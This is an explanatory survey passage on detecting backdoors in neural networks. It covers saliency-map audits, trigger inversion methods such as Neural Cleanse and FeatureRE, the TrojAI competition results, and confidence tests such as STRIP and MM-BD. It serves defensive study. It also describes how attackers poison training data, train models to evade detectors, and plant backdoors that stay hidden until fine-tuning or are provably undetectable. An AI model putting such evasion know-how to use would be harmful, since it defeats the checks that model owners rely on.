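Two clean models also produce different maps of the same photograph, because training starts from random weights. A difference counts as a trace of a backdoor only if it is larger than the differences between clean models. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) used 12 clean ResNet-50 models as a reference set, all trained on ImageNet with identical settings but different random seeds. It compared them with 24 ResNet-50s that had something unusual about them, including six with backdoors.

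They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and caricatures. Unlike the other four, caricatures are a form of feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. A caricature starts from a whole layer's activity on one photograph and searches for an image that drives the layer further in the same direction, so it exaggerates whatever the layer has detected.

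For one photograph, let z be the suspect model's map and z₁ to z₁₂ the maps of the reference models. The anomaly score is

A = (average distance from z to z₁ … z₁₂) / (average distance between pairs of reference maps)

A separate network computes the distance, which approximates how different two images look to a person. If the suspect's map is on average 0.30 from the reference maps, and the reference maps are 0.25 from each other, A is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged A over 50 clean test photographs and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than every reference model's.

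Ten of the 24 models were trained in ways that broadly changed their behaviour, for example with heavy noise in every training image. The methods detected nearly all of these models, but most of the ten also had lower accuracy, which an ordinary test would show. The other 14 were the harder cases. The last column of the table gives the results of a second test, in which the methods had to pick out images containing the trigger.

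| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 6) | Models that used a class number printed on the image (of 4) | Models trained without one class or with blurred faces (of 4) | AUC for picking out triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 (17%) | 4 | 0 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 (50%) | 1 | 0 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 (50%) | 1 | 0 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 (67%) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
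| Caricatures | 6 (100%) | 1 | 0 | 0.37–0.93, depending on the layer |

For the second test, they computed A for 40 clean and 40 triggered images and measured how well A separated the two groups, calculating the AUC over images instead of models. Integrated gradients missed five of the six backdoored models but distinguished triggered from clean images almost perfectly in all six.

The two tests give different results because they use different inputs. In the first, every photograph is clean. The backdoored model and the reference models all classify a photograph of a dog as "dog", and their maps highlight the dog. The test can detect the backdoor only if it changes this map more than a new random seed would. In the second test, half of the images contain the trigger. On those images, the backdoored model predicts the target class and its map shifts to the trigger, while the reference models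 still predict "dog" and their maps stay on the dog. The near-perfect scores therefore confirm that maps respond to a trigger that is present, but an inspector without the trigger can't run this test. The scores also don't show how well the maps outline the trigger, which Lin and colleagues measured directly, with much poorer results.

Caricatures show the opposite pattern, probably because a layer's activity includes every feature it detects in the picture, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Training on poisoned data may alter those features slightly for all images, and averaging over 50 photographs and seven layers makes the change visible. The trigger would then be only one of many features in the caricature. No single layer was enough to detect all six backdoored models, and two of the seven layers detected none.

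Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Their reference models differed only in the random seed, whereas real models also differ in design and training, and half of the backdoors were trained in by poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. The caricatures' perfect score is therefore weak evidence that they would work in practice. The failures of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on such easy tests are strong evidence against relying on either method.

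The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, since each backdoored model counts for 17 percentage points. They also depend on the network that measures the distance. Guided backpropagation detected four of the backdoored models with the original network, but only one with one alternative and five with another. Denain and Steinhardt call their results robust to the choice of network, which is true of the results overall but hardly of guided backpropagation.

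### Shortcuts that the inspector doesn't know about

Saliency maps of clean inputs have similar trouble revealing shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a feature to the training images of one class so that models would learn to rely on it. The feature was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers kept models that switched to the chosen class on more than 85% of other images when the feature was added. This percentage is equivalent to an attack success rate, so the models were in effect backdoored.

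They then compared maps of the same clean image from an affected model and a normal one, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. In the tests with the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for three other methods, including integrated gradients. They concluded that the maps would not reveal a feature to someone who did not already suspect it.

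The first range supports this better than the second. By the rule of thumb that Adebayo and his co-authors use, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so these maps did differ considerably. But their measure doesn't include a comparison between two normal models, so the difference may be due to retraining alone. Denain and Steinhardt's ratio adds that comparison. In any case, an inspector with a single model sees only one of the two maps, so cannot compare them.

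The maps were also inconclusive when the image contained the feature. When a normal model received an image with the tag, its maps still partly resembled one that highlights only the tag (0.41 to 0.81), although the model did not use the tag. As with the horse pictures, only a test with and without the tag can show whether the model uses it.

The paper also reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") on whether they would recommend it for use. Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on an irrelevant feature. Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the answer, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on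 a concept the user defines with examples. A control group saw only the model's predictions.

| Median rating of the defective model | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

When participants had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the model by a point, but only to the middle of the scale, so they became less sure of the model without rejecting it. Only participants who were warned and given TCAV rejected it. But TCAV requires someone to name the concept first. When the tag was not among the concepts tested, TCAV's results did not differ significantly between affected and normal models.

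*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But it, too, judges a method by comparing explanations from affected and unaffected models, so a positive result shows that the maps contain the information but doesn't show that a person with only one model could extract it.

### Which traces hold up

An oddity in the saliency map for the class the model predicts on a clean image is the least dependable trace of a backdoor, though most people would look for it first. Such maps failed to reveal backdoors even when compared with those of reference models nearly identical to the suspect. Maps for the other classes are more promising and need no second model, but the evidence for them comes from a few dozen small networks in *NeuronInspect* and three larger ones in Akhtar and Jalwana's study. Neither study tested enough clean models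 to show that the trace is absent when there is no backdoor.

Finding the traces with better evidence always requires other models. Caricatures need a set of clean twins, and the detectors for ghost neurons and for agents need labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. Of these methods, only the detector for agents has worked in a new setting without adjustment, and that setting was a variation on the first. TrojAI supplied hundreds of such models, but Denain and Steinhardt point out that there may be none for a large new model. Comparing it with older models would mostly show that it is different.

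## Reconstructing a trigger from the model

An inspector with one model and only clean pictures can still pick a class and use optimisation to search for an input that the model assigns to it. If a backdoor targets that class, the search may reproduce the trigger or something close to it, because adding the trigger is one way to make the model choose that class.

### Synthesising a picture of a class

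The simplest search of this kind is feature visualisation of a class. It starts from noise or from a photograph and changes the picture I step by step to increase

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the model's score for class c and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The number λ controls how strongly the search avoids extreme pixels.

The finished picture mixes the trigger with the ordinary features of the class, because both raise the same score. The invented score from the discussion of saliency maps, S = 0.5a + 8 · max(0, t − 0.7), illustrates this. With λ = 0.1, the search raises the ordinary evidence a to 2.5, beyond which the penalty would grow faster than the score. The final trigger strength t depends on where the search starts. If it starts at t = 0.8, the score rises steeply with t, so t climbs to 1 and the picture contains both strong class features and the full trigger.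 If it starts at t = 0.5, where the score is flat, the penalty pulls t down to 0 and the trigger never appears.

A synthesised "speed limit" image might therefore contain red rings, digits and a yellow square, all overlapping. Someone who has never seen the trigger can't tell which of these the attacker planted.

*TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to detect backdoored models. The researchers altered some pictures to maximise a model's score for a class and others to minimise it, then added random patches or faint noise patterns. They computed a gradient map of each picture for every model under test and made histograms of the largest values. The classifier, trained on histograms from models known to be clean or backdoored, then labelled each model as one or the other. The added patterns were not the real triggers, but the researchers found by experiment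 that random noise patterns helped to expose noise backdoors.

They tested this on small image classifiers from a 2022 competition. The average AUC was 0.84 for backdoors triggered by noise blended over the whole picture and 0.57 for those triggered by patches, which is little better than guessing. They also report 96% accuracy for the blended triggers, which is hard to reconcile with the AUC. If two thirds of the tested models were clean, as among the competition's clean and blended-backdoor models, a detector with 96% accuracy would have an AUC of at least 0.88.

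### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion reduces the mixing by searching for one small change that works on many existing pictures, instead of searching for a whole new picture. A small change leaves little room for drawing a complete speed limit sign.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test for backdoors. Suppose a sticker of 16 pixels makes a model classify every picture as class c. The smallest change that sends every picture to c is then at most 16 pixels, while sending every picture to another class usually takes a much larger change. An inspector can therefore look for a planted trigger by checking whether one class needs an unusually small change, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

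The search uses a mask m and a pattern Δ. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask holds a number from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it completely). Applied to a clean picture x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class c, Neural Cleanse then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), c) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. The loss is large when the model f does not classify x′ as c, and |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, which is the size of the change in pixels. A higher λ gives a smaller mask that works less often. Wang, Yao and their co-authors adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still went to c.

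The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether any is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse uses an outlier test much like the one in NeuronInspect:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. As in NeuronInspect, an index above 2 counts only if the size is below the median.

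Take a model with ten classes and these invented mask sizes:

92, 88, 101, 95, 17, 90, 105, 97, 86, 99

The median is 93.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 5.5, 7.5, 1.5, 76.5, 3.5, 11.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 5.5, and their median is 5.5. The class at 17 has an index of 76.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 9.4, far above the threshold. The next most unusual class, at 105, has an index of 1.4 and is above the median anyway. Because the test uses medians, the value of 17 hardly affects the centre and spread used to calculate its index.

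Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, to recognize digits, German road signs and, in two models, faces. The trigger in these four was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face models that another group had backdoored with triggers covering 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

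Neural Cleanse flagged the true target every time. However, it also flagged 23 other classes in a face model with 1,283 classes, and one other class in a second face model. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the average, which would be 29 classes out of 1,283. Some wrong flags are therefore to be expected when a model has so many classes. (The clean version of the same model had none, so real mask sizes don't follow the curve closely.)

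Six clean models are too few to estimate how often the test would raise false alarms, and Neural Cleanse did less well in NeuronInspect's tests.

### How closely the reconstructions match

The search returns a mask and pattern that work, which may not be the attacker's. The table compares their sizes in pixels.

| Model | Planted trigger | Reconstruction | Reconstruction as a share of the original |
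|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Faces, square trigger from another group | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger from another group | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the first four models, the reconstruction was in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, though on colour pictures many of its pixels were not white. In the last two, it was in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the original trigger. All six reconstructions still had attack success rates above 97.5%.

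Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. A model doesn't necessarily learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the original. The penalty on size also removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need. The differences are largest for the last two models because their attackers designed the triggers to excite particular neurons and then strengthened the link from those neurons to the target. Many other patterns excite the same neurons, and the search finds the smallest.

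The reconstructed trigger resembled the real one more closely in its effect on the model's neurons than in its appearance. The researchers identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the real trigger. In the road-sign model, the average activity of these neurons was 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the reconstruction and 304 with the real trigger. In the face model with the square trigger, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the reconstruction activated these neurons only about half as strongly as the real trigger did.

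This difference matters when an owner uses the reconstruction to repair the model, for example by switching off the neurons that respond to it. In the face model with the square trigger, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the reconstruction's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An owner who tested the repair with only the reconstruction would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

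A second repair worked much better. The researchers took a small sample of training pictures, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the model on the sample once. The real trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped by 3.6 points in the road-sign model and by less, or not at all, in the others.

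### Where the small-patch assumption fails

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small. On 32 by 32 pixel images of road signs, the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold once the white square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits but 39% for the face model with 1,283 classes, because reaching an ordinary class takes a larger mask in models with more classes.

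The outlier test also depends on few classes being targets. When more than eight of the 43 road-sign classes had their own triggers, classes that needed only a small mask were no longer unusual, and the test failed. The search still recovered all the triggers, so an inspector who looks at the masks may notice a backdoor that the index misses, if people can recognise such reconstructions.

The search returns only one trigger per class, so a single run misses any others with the same target. When the researchers planted nine triggers with the same target, each a white square in a different position, one run found only one of them. After three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to remove it, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time.

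A class-conditional trigger requires the most extra work, because the inspector has to search separately for every pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

#### Cost

Even one search per class can be slow. On one graphics card, Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total, and they estimated up to 17 days for their largest models. They reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing the searches only for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones for comparison.

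K-Arm (2021) improves the mask for one class at a time, repeatedly choosing which class to work on next and favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking fast. The choice is partly random, so a class that starts badly can still be chosen later. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another earlier method, and was slightly more accurate.

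Two TrojAI models show why the rate of shrinking matters. In one, the target had the smallest mask after the first round. In the other, the target's mask was still larger than many others in the fifth round and stood out only later. An inspector who kept only the smallest masks from the first round would have missed the second backdoor.

#### Messy masks and missing data

The optimisation often produces a mask of scattered specks that no attacker would use as a sticker. TABOR adds penalties for scattered and oversized masks. TopoTrigger, from one of TrojAI's research teams, penalises the number of separate pieces in the mask. It also runs the optimisation several times and rewards each run for finding a different pattern, since the first one that works may not be the planted one. A classifier then judges the candidates by shape, colour and success rate. The classifier's accuracy rose by about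 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of practice models, so this approach again depends on having other models to learn from.

DeepInspect relaxes a different requirement, the supply of clean pictures, by generating substitutes from the model itself.

#### Triggers that are not patches

The mask-and-pattern formula fails when the trigger is a colour filter. The filter changes every pixel, so the mask can't be small. It also changes each picture differently, whereas the formula puts the same colours on all of them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) moved the mask from the pixels to the model's internal features.

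They argue that if a trigger works on any picture, the features representing it should have much the same values whatever else the picture contains. To check this, they backdoored small image classifiers in six ways and picked out the 3% of neurons most important to each backdoor. Most triggered pictures produced similar activity in those neurons, and clean pictures did not.

Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model in two. Part A turns the picture x into features a = A(x) at the last convolutional layer, and part B turns the features into an answer. The search adjusts a transformation F, itself a neural network that alters whole pictures, and a mask m over the features. It minimises

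loss(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), c)

where t is the average of the masked features over the transformed pictures. In other words, it takes the features of a clean picture, overwrites the masked ones with t and checks whether the rest of the model answers c. Three limits keep the search realistic:

- F(x) must stay close to x, because attackers usually want triggered pictures to look normal.
- The masked features must vary little from one transformed picture to another.
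- The mask may cover at most about 5% of the features.

If the overwritten features lead to c more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

The table shows the share of models that each method correctly classified as backdoored or clean. Each row covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so guessing would give 50%. All were ResNet-18 networks for small photographs. ABS is an older method that starts from single neurons that can switch the model's answer.

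| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Pattern that differs for every picture | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm made no errors on patch triggers but flagged none of the 20 models with a filter trigger. A clean result from a patch search is therefore almost no evidence that a model is free of other kinds of trigger. FeatureRE's results are less certain than they look in the table, because its developers ran the comparison and used the older methods with their default settings. In another test, an attacker who knew about FeatureRE and trained the model to evade it reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, although the backdoored model also became less accurate on clean pictures.

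UNICORN (2023) generalises further by treating every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, which need not be pixels. A filter or a faint wave pattern, for example, may be simple to describe in terms of the picture's frequencies. UNICORN therefore searches for the mask, the pattern and a suitable transformation of the picture together. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers it found for eight kinds of attack worked 95.6% of the time on average. That figure is for backdoored models. An inspector also needs to know how often the same search succeeds on clean models, because a search with more freedom can find a working change where nobody planted one.

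Wang, Mei and colleagues saw this trade-off on a small scale. When they allowed F to change pictures only very slightly, FeatureRE missed two of 20 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. With a limit seven times looser, it missed none but wrongly flagged three clean models. Strong natural features of a class are a major source of such false alarms.

#### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but an object detector proposes many boxes and gives a class for each. The inspector therefore has to guess which object the trigger affects, which class that object turns into, which box changes and where the trigger goes. In TrojAI's tenth round, backdoor detection methods had ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar methods needed 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

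ODSCAN brings this down to a few hundred seconds. It works in three stages:

1. Use a few clean pictures to select the pairs of source and target class that look most promising.
2. For each pair, search for a trigger near the source object. At first the search tries to change all the boxes, and after a few steps it continues only with those where the target's score has risen most.
3. Check how often the trigger changes the picture's result and how confident the model is in the changed box.

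The search considers only polygons, because it is much easier for an attacker to stick a patch on a real object than to change the colours of a whole street. Some TrojAI models had learned to respond to one specific pattern and ignore similar ones, so an inexact reconstruction often worked only 50–70% of the time. Specially optimised patches can also succeed more than 50% of the time on clean models. Because the success rate alone can't separate backdoored models from clean ones, the third stage also uses confidence.

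On 594 models from two rounds, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification. In round 10, its AUC was 0.951, just behind a customised version of ODSCAN. That round had only two model designs and one dataset, which favoured detectors trained on the practice models. Round 13 was more varied. ODSCAN's AUC there was 0.926, and it beat the next-best detector by 21.4%.

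### Results across TrojAI

Other TrojAI teams applied trigger inversion to models that take more than one kind of input. TIJO searches for backdoors that need both a trigger in a picture and a trigger in a question about it. Searching for either trigger alone finds nothing, so TIJO adjusts both together. The model extracts the features of detected objects in a separate step, which makes it difficult to search over pixels, so TIJO looks for the visual trigger in those features. On a public benchmark of such models, it raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. For text classifiers, the best inversion method had an AUC of around 0.9.

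In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative was statistical analysis of the weights, which is much faster once the detector is trained but gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. An owner can test a reconstructed trigger, show it to others as evidence and use it to repair the model. Reese and colleagues suggest checking the weights first, then using trigger inversion on the models that look suspicious.

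Trigger searches have different weaknesses depending on where they look. Searches over the input are quick but can miss triggers that are complex or depend on the meaning of a picture. Searches that start from neurons become expensive in large models. Searches over internal features, such as FeatureRE's, handle complex triggers better but may not carry over to other model designs. FeatureRE's accuracy ranged from 86.5% when its developers split the network at the ninth layer to 94.75% when they split it at the last convolutional layer. Adapting a method to a new kind of task took a lot of extra work.

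### What makes a backdoor detectable

A team at Indiana University, also part of TrojAI, tried to explain in general terms why some backdoors are easier to find. They compare two probability distributions over inputs and answers. One describes the ordinary task and the other describes the task that the backdoored model has learned. The distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The team argues that a backdoor is harder to detect when this distance is small, and proves that the distance lies between two limits:

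(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · s ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z) · s

- s is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it.
- β is how common the triggered versions of these inputs are in the backdoored task, relative to how common the originals are in the ordinary task.
- κ is how many times more common the originals are than the triggered versions in ordinary data.
- Δ measures how much the answers to triggered inputs differ between the two tasks, from 0 to 1.
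- Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The limits hold when κ times β is at least 1, which is normally true because triggers are rare in ordinary data.

In an invented example, a trigger has β = 0.1, κ = 1,000 and Δ = 1. The two limits are equal because Δ = 1. The distance is 0.083 if the trigger works on 90% of inputs, but only 0.002, about a fortieth as large, if it works on 2% of inputs, such as stop signs only. This fits the results for the ghost-neuron detector, which did little better than guessing on triggers that worked on only one class.

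The other two quantities matter for triggers that occur naturally. Suppose the first trigger is a common object, which makes κ only 10, and the target is usually a reasonable answer when the object is present, which makes Δ 0.1. The lower limit then drops from 0.083 to 0.009. A model with such a backdoor could be almost indistinguishable from one that has simply learned its data well.

A large distance doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed, because the search also needs a slope to follow. Other TrojAI work found that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered inputs. Patterns close to the trigger then also work, so the search has a larger area to hit. In the invented score at the start of this section, the trigger takes effect at 0.7 of its full strength. If it took effect only at 0.98, a search would have to start almost exactly on the trigger to find it.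 The same research showed that an attacker can shrink the area of working patterns around the trigger without weakening the backdoor much.

Even a thorough search can miss some backdoors. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) cites a 2022 result showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reported in June 2026 that some backdoors stay inactive until the owner adapts the model to a new task, so scans of the downloaded model find nothing.

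### Recovering a trigger from outputs alone

Gradient-based searches need the model's weights. A customer who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs has to try out candidate triggers instead. Hwang and Seok study how many attempts this takes. They accept any trigger with a high enough attack success rate, even if it isn't the planted one, because Neural Cleanse's reconstructions also worked when they didn't match the planted trigger.

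Blind sampling gives a first estimate of how many queries an inspector needs. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 works and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of failure. The formula then gives about 36,900 candidates. If every candidate's true success rate is at least ten percentage points from the threshold, 745 test pictures are enough to judge each one. The total is about 27 million queries, but fewer may be enough if the inspector uses each answer to choose the next query.

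How much that helps depends on which wrong labels the models give. Hwang and Seok built two families of backdoored models, FAST and SLOW. In both, the inspector knows the target and has a public list of candidate triggers, exactly one of which works on any given model. Each candidate has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families, and across each family as a whole it produces every label equally often. The families differ only in which models give which wrong label.

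With 24 possible models, FAST takes at most four queries and SLOW at most seven. The main group in each family has 16 models. In FAST, a wrong answer can rule out half of the group, leaving eight, then four, two and one. In SLOW, a query may rule out only one model. If the inspector learns only whether the answer was the target, and not which wrong label the model gave, both families take 23 queries.

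| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if the inspector sees only "target" or "not target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of family size for FAST and in proportion to family size for SLOW. Allowing some fixed chance of failure doesn't remove the difference. To show that real networks can behave like this, Hwang and Seok trained classifiers for small photographs at all three sizes, with black-and-white patterns of 4 by 4 pixels as candidates. All 6,048 answers matched the design, and even the least accurate model classified 94.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.1% for the clean model they started from.

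A backdoor's success rate therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to recover from the model's outputs. But the researchers designed these families to make that point, and nobody has shown that ordinary backdoors resemble either one. Their inspector also has a short list that is certain to contain a working trigger, and knows in advance how every possible model would answer. A real customer has no such list or knowledge, and there are far too many possible 4 by 4 patterns alone to list.

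## Overconfidence as a sign of a trigger

An inspector who has no trigger and no list of candidate triggers can still examine how confident the model is in its answers. A backdoored model is often unusually confident when the trigger is present, so ODSCAN uses confidence to check the triggers it reconstructs. Other tests use confidence as their main evidence, and some of them reconstruct nothing.

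### Confidence, margin and entropy

A classifier first computes a raw score g for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ)

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The margin of a class is its raw score minus the highest score among the other classes. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

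H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and for three equally likely classes it is 1.58 bits.

| Raw scores of three classes | Margin of the first | Probability of the first | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.76 bits |
| 12, 2, 1 | 10 | 99.99% | 0.001 bits |
| 20, 2, 1 | 18 | 99.999998% | 0.0000006 bits |

Each step down the table raises the margin by 8, but the first step raises the probability by 16 percentage points and the second by less than a hundredth of a point. If every class of a model can reach 99.99% on some input, the probabilities barely distinguish the classes, but their margins may still differ widely. Margins are also easier to search with, because the slope of the probability is almost zero once the probability is close to 1.

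A highly confident model is overconfident only if it is right less often than its confidence implies, for example if only 70 of 100 answers given with 95% confidence are correct. Gu and colleagues' model was 95% confident that the stop sign with a real Post-it was a speed limit sign. If it was that confident about stop signs with stickers in general, it was badly overconfident, since it misclassified about nine in ten of them.

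An inspector without the trigger can't measure accuracy on triggered inputs. The inspector therefore tests for high confidence on inputs that give the model little reason for it, such as two photographs blended together or an image that started as random noise.

### Why poisoning enlarges margins

The usual training loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. The loss is 0.17 in the first row of the table and 0.00006 in the second. It never reaches zero, so further training keeps increasing the margin.

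The training examples of an ordinary class vary, so they partly push the model in different directions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give the example of birds, which differ in species, pose and lighting. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example and always comes with the same label, so all of those examples strengthen the same connection. *MM-BD* argues that this overfitting widens the margin by raising the target class's score and lowering the scores of the other classes.

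They support this with a short calculation for a linear model, in which the score of a class is the product of a weight vector w and the input. Suppose that training gives every example a margin of at least 5. Let x be a clean stop sign and v a trigger pattern that the attacker adds to it, with "speed limit" as the target. Then

(w_stop − w_limit) · x ≥ 5

(w_limit − w_stop) · (x + v) ≥ 5

Adding the two lines gives (w_limit − w_stop) · v ≥ 10. The trigger has to contribute at least twice the minimum margin because it must cancel the evidence for a stop sign and then raise the limit score at least 5 above the stop score.

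This makes a large margin plausible but doesn't prove that the target class will have the largest one. The numbers 10 and 5 are both minimums, and some clean images of another class may have margins far above 5. Real networks also aren't linear.

Wang, Xiang and their co-authors showed the effect in a small experiment. They trained a network with three hidden layers on points in a plane from three classes, with 500 examples of each, and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, and the difference was clearer with 100 points. More poisoning also raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, so making a backdoor more reliable may also make it easier to detect.

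### Blending images with STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test incoming images while a model is in use. If a trigger can override any picture, they reasoned, it should also override a second picture laid over the first. The test has four steps:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images.
2. Run the model on every blend and compute the entropy of its probabilities.
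3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

In their example, the model gives several different answers when a clean handwritten 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the same 8 has a small square in the corner, the model classifies every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

The owner can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. On one set of small photographs, the average entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If these values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.28 should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. All 2,000 triggered images in the test fell below that threshold.

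STRIP's entropy formula measures how certain the model's prediction is for each blend, not whether the predictions agree, so it doesn't quite match the idea behind the test. If a model puts all its probability on 3 for one blend and on 5 for another, the entropy is zero for both, and STRIP would flag the image even though the prediction changed. The test works only if blending makes the model's predictions uncertain for clean images.

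The 2019 tests of STRIP used small convolutional networks. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the five combinations of trigger and dataset. In the fifth, a square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%, which is more than the "less than 1%" that the paper states for its case studies. STRIP also made no errors with a large cartoon trigger laid over the whole image, although the lowest entropy of a clean image (0.0035) was only slightly above the highest of a triggered one (0.0024).

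STRIP is also fast. On road signs, ten blends were enough, and checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak against class-conditional triggers. They tested a trigger that worked on seven of ten classes. Triggered and clean images had visibly different entropies overall, but a model's owner would need triggered examples to choose an entropy threshold that separates them. The method is probably weak here because such a backdoor needs features of the original class as well as the trigger, and blending obscures those features.

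In 2021 Kiourti and colleagues found further weaknesses in STRIP. In some backdoored models for road signs and clothing, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. When the trigger was on the main part of the image, triggered images sometimes had higher entropy than clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on their entropy being lower.

*NCCR* (2025) tested STRIP on ResNet-34 models for small photographs and road signs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, STRIP scored 0.98 to 0.99 for patches but 0.63 to 0.74 for blended images, wave patterns and simulated reflections. *STEP* (2026) found a similar division in audio. STRIP's AUC for separating triggered from clean recordings was at least 99.97% for an added tone and an added natural sound, but 76% and 77% for two triggers that transformed the recording. STRIP's blending often destroys this kind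 of trigger, so the model's answer changes as it would for a clean recording.

The owner's training method can also make the test fail. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) applied STRIP to poisoned models trained to work equally well on common and rare groups in the data. No entropy threshold flagged the triggered images without also flagging clean ones. The researchers partly attribute this to strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data and keeps it from becoming very confident about any image, including triggered ones.

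Like the other tests of incoming images, STRIP can't clear a downloaded model in advance.

### Searching for the largest margin

MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, tests the model itself and needs no pictures at all. For each class c, it searches for the image x that maximises

g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)

The search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient to increase the margin, keeping every pixel within the range of a real image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues repeat this from 30 starting points and keep the largest margin. The procedure resembles the class feature visualisation described earlier, but the inspector uses only the margin, not the resulting image. The method therefore works the same way whether the trigger is a patch or a pattern over the whole image.

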